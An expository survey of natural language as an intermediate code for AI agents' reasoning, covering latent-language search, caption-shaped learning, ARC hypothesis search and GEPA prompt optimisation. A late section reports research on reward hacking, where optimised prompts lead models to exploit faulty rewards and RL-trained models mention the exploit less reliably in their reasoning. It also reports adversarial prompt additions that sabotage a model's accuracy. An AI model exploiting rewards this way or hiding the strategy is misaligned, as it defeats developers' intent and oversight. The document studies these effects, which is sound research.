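# Natural language as an intermediate code for thinking and planning in AI agents

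## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. To use its observations, it must first turn them into an internal representation. If the agent's later computation uses that representation, it is called an intermediate code. The hypothesis is that ordinary language, such as English, can be this code, and that the same language can serve several purposes at once: stating a guess about the world, naming the next subgoal, keeping a memory, passing a message between parts of the system, and working through a problem step by step.

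*Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) illustrates this with a treasure hunt. A simulated agent moves around a two-dimensional map with water to avoid and several landmarks, including a heart. The agent ends each episode by digging in a square, and it gets a reward if the treasure is there. Within one task the treasure always lies at the same offset from the same landmark, say two steps left of the heart, but the map changes between episodes and the heart moves with it, so memorising the winning square doesn't help. Nothing in the agent's observations shows that landmarks and offsets matter, and an agent that starts with random moves may need thousands of episodes to find the pattern. An agent that can try out sentences has a large advantage, because "two steps left of the heart" is one short guess that applies to every map and can be checked with a few digs. The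 agent in the study was not given a description of the task. It drew 100 candidate descriptions and tried each one for ten episodes, 1,000 in total. Text that a system produces for its own use, like these descriptions, is called latent language.

Andreas and his co-authors concluded that forcing decisions through a "linguistic bottleneck" allows stronger generalisation. Goyal and Bengio (2020) give a broader motive in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, where they argue that the variables people handle in conscious thought are "generally verbalizable". They also think that reasoning is probably older than language, since crows and their relatives show some ability to reason.

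### Vectors, policies and tokens

A neural network computes with lists of numbers. It takes in a map as numbers, multiplies and adds them to get a new list, and repeats this through several layers. A list from the middle of the computation is called an internal vector. In the treasure agent, each internal vector holds 64 numbers, and none of them has to correspond to anything a person could name. Training adjusts the network's weights, the constants in those multiplications, to improve its outputs. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) defines reinforcement learning as learning to act so as to maximise future rewards. The agent learns a policy, which is a function from the current state of the world, plus an instruction if there is one, to the next action.

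A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so whatever the model writes becomes input to its later computation. The text it writes before an answer or action is its chain of thought, and the answer or action may or may not depend on that text.

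The choice of code can affect learning because a finite set of examples always fits many rules. Five successful digs fit the rule "two steps left of the heart", but they also fit a list of five maps with a square marked on each. Something besides the data has to favour one rule over the other. Goyal and Bengio describe such built-in preferences, called inductive biases, as "training data in disguise", because a good one reduces the number of examples the learner needs.

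Using English biases a learner towards ideas that are easy to express. Andreas and colleagues point out that "left of the circle" is easy to say, while the average colour saturation of the first five pixels in the third column is awkward to specify. A learner that tries short sentences will test the circle rule early and the pixel rule late or never. This can narrow the search drastically. One of their data sets, made of pictures of coloured shapes, contains 2,643 distinct captions, so choosing among them takes fewer than twelve yes-or-no decisions. The vectors in the same system hold 512 numbers each. A few examples can provide much of the information needed to make twelve binary choices, but far less of what is needed to set 512 free numbers.

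The same narrowness is harmful when the vocabulary does not fit the world. If the treasure's position depended on pixel saturation, a learner confined to short English sentences would search in the wrong place. Goyal and Bengio add that imperfections in a learner's preferences are most visible when the data set is large, presumably because a learner with plenty of examples could have found something better without those preferences.

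### Four claims that often run together

"Language helps agents think" can mean at least four things:

- Language is a good training signal. Descriptions that accompany the training examples improve the network's internal vectors, and the finished system can then do without words.
- Language is a good bottleneck for decisions. A bottleneck is a narrow channel through which all information for a decision must pass, and the claim is that agents decide better when this channel carries words. (The treasure agent's policy still sees the map. What has to fit into the sentence is everything the agent has found out about where the treasure lies.)
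- Language is a good store and message format. Text that one part of a system writes now is usable later, by another part or by a different agent.
- Language is the medium in which the reasoning itself happens. Each written step follows from earlier written steps; the inference does not go on somewhere else and leave the words as a report of it.

Published results already favor the training-signal claim over the bottleneck claim on some tasks and the reverse on another. *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-shot Classification* (2019) describes image classifiers that learned to predict descriptions during training and used no language at test time. They beat the bottleneck design of Andreas and colleagues on two tasks that allow only a few examples per concept, and the bottleneck hurt performance most where descriptions were scarce. Andreas and colleagues had found the reverse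 on a string-editing task. A network that predicted descriptions only as an extra training task got 59% of the test items right, slightly below the 62% of a network with no language, while passing the decision through a description gave 76%. The bottleneck system also learns from descriptions, so the string-editing result counts only against using them solely as an extra training target.

The treasure agent is also an example of a bottleneck without verbal reasoning. One network proposes sentences, the policy acts on each, and the agent selects the one with the highest average reward, without deriving any sentence from another. Conversely, a language model that writes out its steps can reason in words without a bottleneck, because the original question and picture remain in its input and its answer can draw on them as well as on the written steps.

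Language could be useful for storage and messages even if a robot didn't reason in it and descriptions hadn't helped its training. The robot could find an offset entirely in vectors, then leave the note "treasure two left of the heart" for tomorrow's robot. Conversely, written steps might help the system that writes them but be nearly useless to anyone else, if they are full of abbreviations and private meanings. One psychologist of the 1930s held roughly this view of people's silent inner speech.

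### Ancestry in psychology and philosophy

Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech*, studied the talk that young children address to nobody in particular while they play. Children produced more of it when a task got harder. When he put them among children who were deaf or spoke another language, it stopped in most cases, which he took as evidence that this talk grows out of ordinary social speech. On his account, it then becomes speech for oneself, loses its sound around school age and continues as inner speech, with abbreviated grammar and idiomatic meanings. He did not equate inner speech with thought. In his example, a person who sees a barefoot boy in a blue shirt run down the street grasps the scene whole, and has to break it up to put it into words. Jerry Fodor's "language of thought" is a different proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*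 explains that Fodor revived in 1975 the old idea that thinking occurs in a mental language, Mentalese, whose words combine into meaningful sentences. A thinker moves from the Mentalese for "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" to the Mentalese for "Moby Dick is a mammal". Mentalese has no sounds and is not English or any other spoken language, so evidence that thought has a sentence-like structure is not evidence that anyone thinks in English. Its nearest descendant in AI may be the computer program. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes the modern version of the hypothesis as modelling thought by writing and running code, and connects it with agents in which a language model writes a program and an interpreter executes it.

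In Fodor's view, an English sentence contributes to thought by being translated into Mentalese, after which the words are no longer needed. Clark (2006), in *Material Symbols*, compares words to a spade. The gardener's body contains no copy of the spade, and the ability to dig belongs to the two together. In *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche*, Clark argues that a thought put into words is also a stable object that its author can return to and criticise. He expects such stable objects to be valuable to neural networks, whose internal states shift with every change of context. Carruthers, in *Thinking in language?*, gives language a more central role. He treats the mind as partly a set of specialised systems and suggests that natural language is their common language, an early version of the message-format claim. He also holds that conscious reasoning runs on sentences, which anticipates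 the medium claim. *Internalizing communication* (2003), a reply to Carruthers, objects that his evidence fits equally well if words are "not a medium we think in, but a tool we think with". Colas and colleagues apply much of this debate to artificial agents, and propose agents that learn from other people's descriptions and then produce such descriptions for themselves.

### Removing, altering and replacing the text

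All four claims predict that agents that use words to think and plan will often do well, so a good score is not enough to tell which claim is right. To distinguish between them, experiments need to interfere with the intermediate text.

The simplest test is to remove the text and measure performance again. If a system trained with descriptions performs as well without them afterwards, the text worked as a training signal and the language bottleneck was unnecessary. Removing the descriptions from training as well shows whether they contributed anything at all. A drop in performance is harder to interpret. A system that has always written before acting may fail without text simply because the situation is unfamiliar, so a fair comparison trains another system without text from the start. A language model that writes fewer tokens also runs its network fewer times, so removing the text removes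 computation as well as content.

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson tested whether people could solve a spatial problem while their use of language was disrupted. In the experiment, which Clark recounts, people saw where an object was hidden in a room, were turned round until they lost their bearings, and then had to find it. To identify the right corner, they had to combine wall colour with room shape, as in "left of the blue wall". (Andreas and colleagues note that their treasure hunt resembles a related study by Hermer-Vazquez.) People who had to repeat speech from headphones while they searched could not solve the problem. Those who had to copy a rhythm with their hands solved it as usual, although the task loaded working memory at least as heavily, which suggests that distraction alone did not cause the failure. The experiment does not establish that people solved the problem by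 forming a sentence, and Clark thinks words help to hold attention on a combination of cues.

Altering the text is a more demanding test. If an experimenter changes "left" to "right" in the agent's note and the agent walks right, its behaviour depends on what the text means as well as on its presence. A second test changes the wording but keeps the meaning, for example by using "two squares west of the heart", and the agent's behaviour should stay the same. If it changes, the words may have undergone semantic drift, in which parts of a system that train together come to use words in ways that depart from their ordinary meaning.

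Editing an agent's sentences cannot show that they help it, since the agent might follow every edited sentence and do just as well with none. If an edit has no effect, the agent may be ignoring its notes, or the map may have given it enough information to correct the mistake. A useful variant replaces the agent's description with the true one. In the coloured-shapes task of Andreas and colleagues, this raised test accuracy from 70% to 78%, so the classifier was using the description, and some of its errors came from poor descriptions.

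Neither of these interventions shows much about natural language in particular, because an agent with some other compact code, such as Morse or a made-up notation, could pass both. To test whether natural language itself matters, the experimenter has to replace English with another code, such as a programming language or learned vectors, and keep everything else the same. Working systems exist on both sides of one such comparison. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) cites agents that plan directly in sentences and others in which a language model translates the sentences into a structured model of the world.

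It is hard to compare English with another code while holding everything else equal. Language models have read far more English than any planning notation, so English may win only because of that training. Vectors may win only because a vector can carry more information per step than a token. Sometimes the rival code also comes with software that runs it exactly. Andreas and colleagues compared English with regular expressions, an exact notation for patterns in text. English scored slightly higher, 80% to 76%, when a learned network had to interpret both, but regular expressions reached 90% when an exact program ran them. It is debatable which of these comparisons holds everything else equal.

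People who speak two languages offer an unusually clean test because the language can change while the person and the sum stay the same. Clark describes work by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, who trained Russian-English bilinguals on a set of sums in one language and then tested them on the same sums in both. Switching languages did not hurt their performance on approximate answers, but they were much faster at exact answers in the language of their training. An artificial agent might likewise rely on words for one part of a task and not at all for another.

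## Learning a task by searching over descriptions of it

Suppose a system sees five words, each before and after the same unknown edit, and has to make that edit to a sixth word. If it adjusts a network's weights until the outputs match the five examples, a vast number of settings will fit, and most of them get the sixth word wrong. Multitask learning eases the problem by sharing most of the weights across many related tasks, so that only a short list of numbers, θ, has to fit the new examples. Andreas and colleagues kept this arrangement but replaced θ with an English sentence, w.

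This requires a network that can act on a sentence. They call it the interpretation model and write it as f(x; η, w). It takes an input x and a description w, and uses weights η to compute an output. In the word-editing task, x is a word, w might be "replace every o with u n", and the output is the edited word. Pretraining uses a large set of other tasks for which people have supplied both examples and descriptions. If task i has the description wᵢ and the examples (xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ), pretraining looks for

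η* = argmin over η of Σᵢ Σⱼ L( f(xᵢⱼ; η, wᵢ), yᵢⱼ )

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer y, and "argmin" means the value that makes the sum smallest. When a new task arrives, the weights stay at η* and the sentence becomes the unknown:

w* = argmin over w of Σⱼ L( f(xⱼ; η*, w), yⱼ )

The system needs descriptions in pretraining but not for the new task. An untrained network does not connect the word "last" with the end of a string. It can learn this connection, which researchers call grounding, only from tasks where somebody has written down the rule. After that, it can test any description against new examples, wherever the description came from.

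Finding the best sentence is still hard. There are far too many sentences to try them all, and a sentence can't be adjusted in small steps that each reduce the loss a little, as weights can in training. For example, no sentence is slightly along the way from "first letter" to "last letter". So Andreas and colleagues trained another network, the proposal model q, on the same pretraining tasks in reverse. It reads the examples and learns to assign a high probability to the description that a person wrote. On a new task, q only supplies candidates. The system draws a fixed number of sentences from q, uses f to compute the total loss of each on the examples, and keeps the sentence with the lowest total.

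### One search by hand

One of their word-editing tasks leaves "fruitlessly" and "sandier" unchanged, but turns "washers" into "washemu", "revelries" into "revelrimu" and "dewlaps" into "dewlamu". Suppose q proposes three sentences:

- A: replace the last two letters with "mu"
- B: if the word ends with an s, replace the last two letters with "mu"
- C: replace a final s with "mu"

A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output. As an invented example, if f gives the correct output a probability of 1/2 when the sentence implies it and 1/128 when it doesn't, the losses in base 2 are 1 and 7.

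| Candidate | fruitlessly | sandier | washers | revelries | dewlaps | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 23 |

The system keeps B and applies it to the sixth word, "prompters", which correctly becomes "promptemu". But A, the wrong rule, also gives "promptemu", so a correct answer on the test word doesn't prove that the system found the right description.

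The human annotator wrote sentence B. The real system instead settled on "change last to m u if consonant", which, read as ordinary English, would change "sandier" too. It still produced "promptemu". The loss measures how f responds to a sentence, and f can respond differently from an English speaker.

### Shapes, strings and treasure

In the picture experiment, each problem shows four images that all fit some caption, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and the task is to decide whether a fifth image fits too. The experiment used 9,000 problems for pretraining and 1,000 for testing, and the system sampled ten captions per problem. The main baseline, meta-learning without language, trains a network on many problems to average the vectors of the four images and compare the average with the fifth image's vector. It got 64% of the test problems right, where guessing gives 50%. A multitask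 network got 59%, and the search over captions got 70%.

The caption search kept its advantage on concepts that had never appeared in pretraining. On validation problems (a set for checking progress before the final test), it scored 70% on familiar concepts and 72% on new ones, while the multitask network fell from 64% to 49%, which is no better than chance. Another baseline, interesting in light of later work, was a meta-learning network that also learned to predict captions but then did not use them. It scored 69% on the new concepts, against 62% for the network without captions. Its overall test score was only 64%, so Andreas and colleagues gave the result little attention.

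The system's captions rarely matched the true ones, which fits poorly with the idea that it learns by finding the right description. Some mismatches are harmless, as when it wrote that a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse and the true caption put the white ellipse to the left of the green cross. Others are errors. For images of a red ellipse to the right of another ellipse, it chose "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle", yet still classified the fifth image correctly. Andreas and colleagues point out that part of a caption can be enough to rule an image out. The caption does matter, as the rise to 78% with the true one showed. But a partly correct caption seems to work as a set of cues (red, something on the right), so it would be misleading to read it as the system's account of the images.

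For string editing, Andreas and colleagues showed the examples to paid online workers and asked them to explain the rule. They used 3,000 tasks for pretraining and 500 for testing. Further runs on the validation tasks show where the description search got its lead over meta-learning without language (76% to 62% on the test):

| Code for the rule | One candidate drawn | 100 candidates drawn | Annotated rule supplied | Exact program runs the inferred rule |
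|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (meta-learning) | 66% | – | – | – |
| English | 66% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Regular expressions | 60% | 76% | 88% | 90% |

When the proposal model supplied only one sentence, English gave no advantage over a network without language. The whole gain came from sampling many sentences and checking them against the examples. Regular expressions gained about as much from the same procedure. So the experiment is good evidence that guessing and checking in a compact code helps, but weaker evidence that English in particular does.

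The inferred English descriptions also did better than the workers' own (80% to 75%), but some of the workers' descriptions were poor. Some workers wrote that they had no idea, and one described a rule with the single letter "e". With correct regular expressions, the learned interpreter reached 88%. The exact program did slightly better even with inferred expressions, because it makes no mistakes in applying them. In one case the system found the right rule, "change all o to u n", but then turned "regulation" into "regulatinun" instead of "regulatiunn".

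In the treasure hunt, the agent chooses descriptions by reward instead of loss. It starts with no examples, so the proposal model samples plausible hints without conditioning on anything. Pretraining used 250 tasks with human descriptions and demonstrations by an expert policy, and the test used 50 others. The agent tried 100 descriptions, kept the best, and then fine-tuned its policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. Reward stayed low during the trials and jumped once the agent had chosen a description. It was then immediately higher than the reward of an agent with a trainable vector for each task, and fine-tuning raised it further. It didn't reach the maximum straight away, probably because the interpreter had overfitted to the pretraining maps.

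This comparison leaves open whether sentences are better things to try than vectors from a well-trained set. The agent that used vectors adapted by making small adjustments towards higher reward, rather than by trying 100 candidate vectors and keeping the best. The result therefore shows that trying sentences is faster than adjusting vectors from scratch, as expected when random behaviour almost never finds the treasure.

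### Keeping the descriptions and dropping the bottleneck

The design of Andreas and colleagues uses captions twice. They shape the network's image vectors during pretraining, and they carry the decision when a new problem arrives. In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman separated these effects. Their method, language-shaped learning, averages the vectors of a class's example images into a prototype and assigns a new image to the class with the most similar prototype. During training, a second network also tries to write the class's caption from the prototype, and the system minimises the sum

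L_total = L_class + λ · L_caption

where λ sets how much the captions count. To predict the caption, the prototype has to contain information about the properties that the caption names. After training, the system discards the caption writer.

Mu and colleagues tested this on the coloured shapes, with four times as many test problems as before, and on photographs of 200 bird species. In the bird task, the system sees one photograph from each of five unfamiliar species and has to classify new photographs. People wrote the captions by describing individual birds, and each training species had only 20 captions.

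| Accuracy, % | Shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| Captions as a bottleneck | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| Captions in training only | 67.3 | 61.2 |

The two uses of captions performed about equally on shapes, given margins of error of about one point. On birds, the bottleneck did worse than using no language. Some of its sampled captions read well, but others gave a bird the wrong colour or beak, and each error directly affected the decision. The bottleneck improved with more captions per species, but it needed far more language just to approach the baseline. Language-shaped learning gained little beyond 20 captions, and it ran up to 50 times faster at test time.

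This strongly supports the claim that language is a good training signal, although the gains may not require language specifically. When Mu and colleagues shuffled the words within each caption, performance barely dropped on shapes but did drop on birds. When they swapped captions between tasks, performance dropped on shapes, while on birds it was no worse than with no captions. For shapes, at least, a bag of relevant words worked nearly as well as a sentence. They accept that lists of attributes would probably give similar gains, and defend language mainly because it is easier to collect, since nobody has to decide beforehand which attributes are relevant.

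The image classification results count against the bottleneck claim. String editing is harder to judge. The bottleneck did much better there than training on descriptions alone, but Mu and colleagues attribute that baseline's weakness to its design. It had separate networks for the examples and the new item, and only the examples' network learned from descriptions. They did not rerun string editing with this flaw fixed, so the true gap may be smaller. Some gap would probably remain, because a bottleneck lets the system write down 100 rival rules and check each one against the examples, which a prototype doesn't allow. That checking added 14 points. The method of Mu and colleagues doesn't carry over directly to the treasure hunt, which has no examples at the start to average into a prototype.

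The claims about storage and reasoning are unaffected. Only the bottleneck system ends up with a sentence that another system could use, which is an advantage if anyone wants to pass on what it learned.

### Hypotheses in words from a large language model

The bottleneck failed on birds because a small network trained on a few thousand captions wrote poor descriptions. A large language model writes much better ones, and its general training also gives it some ability to act on them. It can serve as both q and f without pretraining on tasks paired with descriptions.

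In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4 on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about coloured grids. In each puzzle, a few pairs of grids illustrate a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. GPT-4 wrote 64 candidate rules in English for each puzzle and condensed them to eight. It then wrote eight Python programs for each rule. The system ran the programs on the example grids, and if none produced the correct output for every example, it returned the errors to GPT-4 for up to three rounds of revision.

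On 100 ARC puzzles, GPT-4 got 17% right when it answered directly, 23% when it wrote programs without first stating a rule, and 30% with the full procedure. Most of the gain from 23% to 30% may come from fixing bugs rather than from stating the rule in English, because the full procedure scored only 24% before any revision, and Wang and colleagues mention no revision rounds for the programs-only run. Two simpler sets of puzzles give clearer evidence that English rules help. On one-dimensional versions of the grids, they raised the score from 61% to 73%, even though the programs-only run had more programs to choose from. On puzzles about lists of numbers, with 64 programs in each run, they raised it from 59% to 69%. On a set of spreadsheet-style string edits, both versions scored 94%, which left little room for English rules to help.

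When GPT-4 applied a stated rule to the grid itself, it solved only 19% of the puzzles, even when a person had written the rule. With the same human-written rules and Python to execute them, it solved 45%. GPT-4 was fairly good at proposing rules, finding a correct one for 49 of the 100 puzzles, but bad at applying them. Some correct rules also failed when GPT-4 translated them into programs. A human rule that mentioned a "color pattern" on the left side led it to copy the wrong columns, while its own rule, which specified a 3x3 coloured square, produced a working program.

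Jeremy Berman led the ARC contest in 2024 with an evolutionary search over Python programs, which generated candidates, kept the best and varied them. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, reports that the search raised a model's score to 53.6%, from 14% without the search. Berman's 2025 article *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes the same method with English instructions in place of Python. He told the newsletter Roko's Basilisk that many of the grid rules are easier to describe in words than in code, and that models had become strong enough to check the descriptions themselves. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, adds that this was not possible with models weaker than Grok 4, a 2025 model.

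The English version led on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with about 30%. It is hard to credit English for this, since the underlying model had also changed and ARC Prize describes a rival entry by E. Pang that ran the same kind of loop in Python. The lead was short-lived, and by February 2026 the best model scored 84.6%, according to the AI company Imbue (2026). Still, the two Berman systems suggest that the choice between English and code depends on the interpreter. A weak interpreter needs rules that a machine can run exactly, so English, which makes rules easy to state, becomes practical only when the interpreter is strong.

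### Prompts as strings to optimise

A prompt is the text used to tell a language model what to do, and people often tune it by trial and error. Automatic prompt optimisation uses a program to do this search. It has the same form as the second optimisation problem above: the weights stay fixed, and the program searches for a string by comparing candidates' scores on examples. Here the string covers a whole class of problems, and can run to a page or more.

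GEPA, whose name stands for Genetic-Pareto, is the best-known recent method. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a pool that contains one short prompt and then repeat the following steps until the budget runs out:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the model with it on a small batch of training problems.
2. Show a language model the prompt, the full transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, and ask for a revised prompt.
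3. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If the score hasn't improved, discard it.
4. Otherwise, score it on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set, but it also revises other prompts during the search. It keeps every prompt that is best on at least one validation problem, unless another prompt does at least as well on every problem. It then picks one of these at random to revise, favoring those that are best on more problems. Across four tasks, this selection method raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3. Always revising the top scorer raised it only to 54.9, because the search got stuck on one strategy.

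Language helps most in the proposal step. In the treasure hunt, q drew sentences without using the results of earlier digs, and a failed dig only lowered the average of one sentence. GEPA's proposer reads what went wrong. In one task, a system had to search for documents twice to answer a question. The starting prompt only named the inputs and the output. The optimised prompt explained that the first search usually covers one entity and that the second should look for a connected entity that is still missing. It added that if the question is about a region's total population and the first document describes one parish in that region, the second search should be for the region.

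Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA had about 3,900 on average. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA averaged 54.9 over six tasks, GRPO 48.9 and the unoptimised system 45.2. GRPO beat GEPA only on AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, by six points.

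Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), who include GEPA's lead author, got a different result in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. They ran reinforcement learning for much longer, and it beat optimised prompts by a wide margin on the tasks below. HoVer and HoVer-hard involve checking claims against several documents, and CodeIO involves giving a program's output.

| Task (Qwen3 8B) | Unoptimised | Prompt optimisation only | Reinforcement learning only | Reported by |
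|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 62.3 | 43.3 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 52.3 | 38.7 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 38.0 | Agrawal and colleagues |
| CodeIO | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 | Tiwari and colleagues |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 | Tiwari and colleagues |

The amount of training is probably a large part of the explanation. On CodeIO, reinforcement learning had run for 1,100 steps of 256 attempts each, or about 280,000 attempts, nearly twelve times as many as GRPO had in the earlier study. The methods also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't show how much each factor matters. It suggests, though, that searching over descriptions is a quick way to learn a task, but that training the weights can eventually reach better performance.

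Other results from Tiwari and colleagues fit that reading. On an artificial task of finding a path through a graph, reinforcement learning made almost no progress for 250 steps because the model rarely succeeded, which left almost nothing to reinforce. When the system also rewrote its prompts based on where each path had failed, it started to earn reward after about 50 steps. Alternating between prompt revision and weight training gave the best final scores, 43.7 on CodeIO and 22.9 on HoVer-hard. Optimising the prompt once and then training the weights was no better than training the weights alone, apparently because weight training eventually taught the model whatever the prompt had contributed.

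*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) found a similar trade-off. Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model as GEPA, but in two of the three environments no prompt fully matched its results. In some runs, the prompt writer could even study answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Either some of what that model had learned was hard to put into a prompt, or the search failed to find a prompt that expressed it.

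GEPA doesn't help on every task. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested it on two newer reasoning models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. It raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 83% to 90% for one model and from 85% to 91% for the other. It improved neither model on HotpotQA, the question-answering task where it had gained 20 points with Qwen3 8B, and for one of them the search returned the prompt it had started with. A longer prompt adds little when a model already approaches the task sensibly with a one-line instruction.

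Any search of this kind also has a statistical problem. If the system tries many candidates and keeps the best, the winner will look good partly by luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the size of the illusion as

expected false gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where k is the number of candidates, n is the number of validation problems, and σ is the standard deviation of the score differences between a candidate and the starting prompt. In one of their HotpotQA runs there were nine candidates, 100 problems and a σ of 0.181, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's winning prompt had gained 1.3 points on the validation set, and on new problems it was slightly worse than the original. The same formula applies roughly to the treasure hunt, where the luckiest of 100 useless sentences, after ten episodes each, would look better than average by about one standard deviation of a single episode's reward. A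 correct sentence should stand out by more than that, since it leads to the treasure on map after map. Prompts that differ by two or three points have no such margin.

It may be possible to skip most of the search. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, gave a coding agent a fixed file of past attempts at a task and asked it to write a better prompt in one go. The agent wrote scripts to count failures over the whole file, read the episodes that looked most informative, and turned its findings into rules. One of its prompts noted that a tool had been called 284 times, 123 of them exact duplicates. When all methods could learn only from the same pool of tasks, this beat GEPA on three of four benchmarks, with an average gain of 16.6 points against 10.9, at a cost of about $1.60 per prompt. Singh and colleagues allowed GEPA only 120 scored runs,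 far fewer than the thousands it had in the original study, and with extra validation data the search methods drew level, at two benchmarks each. Even so, it is a long way from string editing in 2017, where one draw from the proposal model was worth nothing and the hundredth made the difference. As proposers improve, less of the work falls to checking. (In this case the proposer also did its counting in code, so English was the form of the result more than the means of getting it.)

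### Whether the words mean what they say

An optimised prompt is a good test case for the worry about "change last to m u if consonant", because a person can read it, edit it and run the model again. Biddulph and Carroll did this in environments with deliberately faulty rewards, where a model could score well by doing something its developers did not want. When GEPA found a prompt that made the model exploit the fault often, the prompt usually described the strategy openly, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less reliably in its chain of thought. Deleting the offending instructions from the prompt reduced the bad behaviour and kept much of the legitimate improvement, so the instructions had the effect they appeared to have. The comparison with reinforcement learning favours prompts somewhat, because Biddulph and Carroll chose faults that a model can exploit without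 written reasoning.

Prompts also carry over from one model to another. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had found with Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger model from a different company. GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, a larger gain than several other optimisers achieved by working on it directly. This is the best evidence in this line of work for using language to store information and pass it between models. Any competent model can use written advice, whereas a change to Qwen's weights would be useless to a model with a different architecture.

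However, a prompt's meaning does not fully determine its effect. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmless-looking additions that lowered the score, a few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its answers with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction, which no reader would have predicted from the text. Biddulph and Carroll also saw a few prompts that induced the unwanted behaviour indirectly, and they cite older methods that search token by token and find prompts that work well but make no sense to people. GEPA's prompts stay readable because a language model writes every candidate in ordinary English.

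## Words and the contents of a shared workspace

A prompt that improves both Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini is a message that two separately trained systems can use. Goyal and Bengio discuss the same kind of message between parts of a single mind. In their example, one part of the brain starts an escape when there is a fire. A second part may detect smoke, or a third may detect flames, and the first should be able to act on a message from either. Both senders therefore need a compatible way to represent "there is a fire".

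Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. It divides the mind into many specialised modules, which work in parallel on tasks such as vision, memory and movement. The modules compete to put information into one small shared store, the global workspace, and whatever gets in is sent to all the others. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) describes some of the evidence. If a person's two eyes receive different pictures, the person sees one and then the other, but never both at once. In another experiment, people who saw the word "dog" without being aware of it were quicker to recognise "puppy" seconds later. Compounds such as "potato soup" had no such effect, apparently because combining two meanings requires the workspace.

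Goyal and Bengio use the theory mainly as a design for neural networks. The same broadcast reaches every module, so a sender can't use a code that only one of them can read. A common code also reduces the number of translations needed. Ten modules with private codes would need 90, one for each direction between each pair, but with a common code they need only 20, one into it and one out of it for each module. Neighbouring modules may still communicate directly, and Goyal and Bengio suggest that people cannot report what passes along those links. They call the common code a lingua franca, but nothing in the theory so far requires it to be English.

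### From narrow attention to nameable variables

The argument linking the workspace to words starts from the observation that conscious processing is slow, serial and narrow. A driver on the usual way home can chat with a passenger, but if roadworks block the route, the driver has to think about what to do and may ask the passenger to be quiet. Habitual processing can take as little as a tenth of a second and uses many brain areas in parallel, while deliberate thought usually takes seconds and handles a few things at a time. Goyal and Bengio suggest that the changing contents of the workspace hold about as much information as a single sentence.

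People can also report what they are conscious of, often in words. From this, Goyal and Bengio infer that people can usually name the high-level variables in conscious thought with a word or phrase. A variable here is anything that can take different values, such as the position of a ball or whether a door is locked. The inference is probably the weakest step in the argument, because researchers usually find out what people are conscious of by asking them. If a mental state counts as conscious only when someone can report it, then conscious contents are reportable by definition. But the rest of the argument requires only that variables with names have certain useful properties, whether or not they are conscious.

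One such property is that each variable depends directly on only a few others. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very few variables and still makes a strong prediction. Pixels are different, since the values of three pixels rarely allow a confident prediction of a fourth. Goyal and Bengio express the idea with a factor graph, which writes the joint probability of all the variables as a product of terms:

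p(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ f₁(group 1) · f₂(group 2) · f₃(group 3) · …

Each factor f takes one group of variables and scores how well their values fit together. The graph is sparse if the groups are small. For example, 20 yes-or-no variables have about a million possible combinations, so a learner that assumes nothing may have to estimate about a million numbers. If 30 factors with three variables each capture all the dependencies, it has to estimate only 240. Many rules also apply to more than one case. The single rule "If X is human and X is hungry, X looks for food" applies to every person.

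Sentences may mention few variables only because they are short, and not because of how the world is structured. The comparison with pixels is a reasonable answer to this objection, because a short statement about arbitrary variables would usually be useless for prediction. If short sentences predict well, the variables they name must be unusual. Goyal and Bengio want one subsystem for the parts of the world that fit these assumptions and another for the rest.

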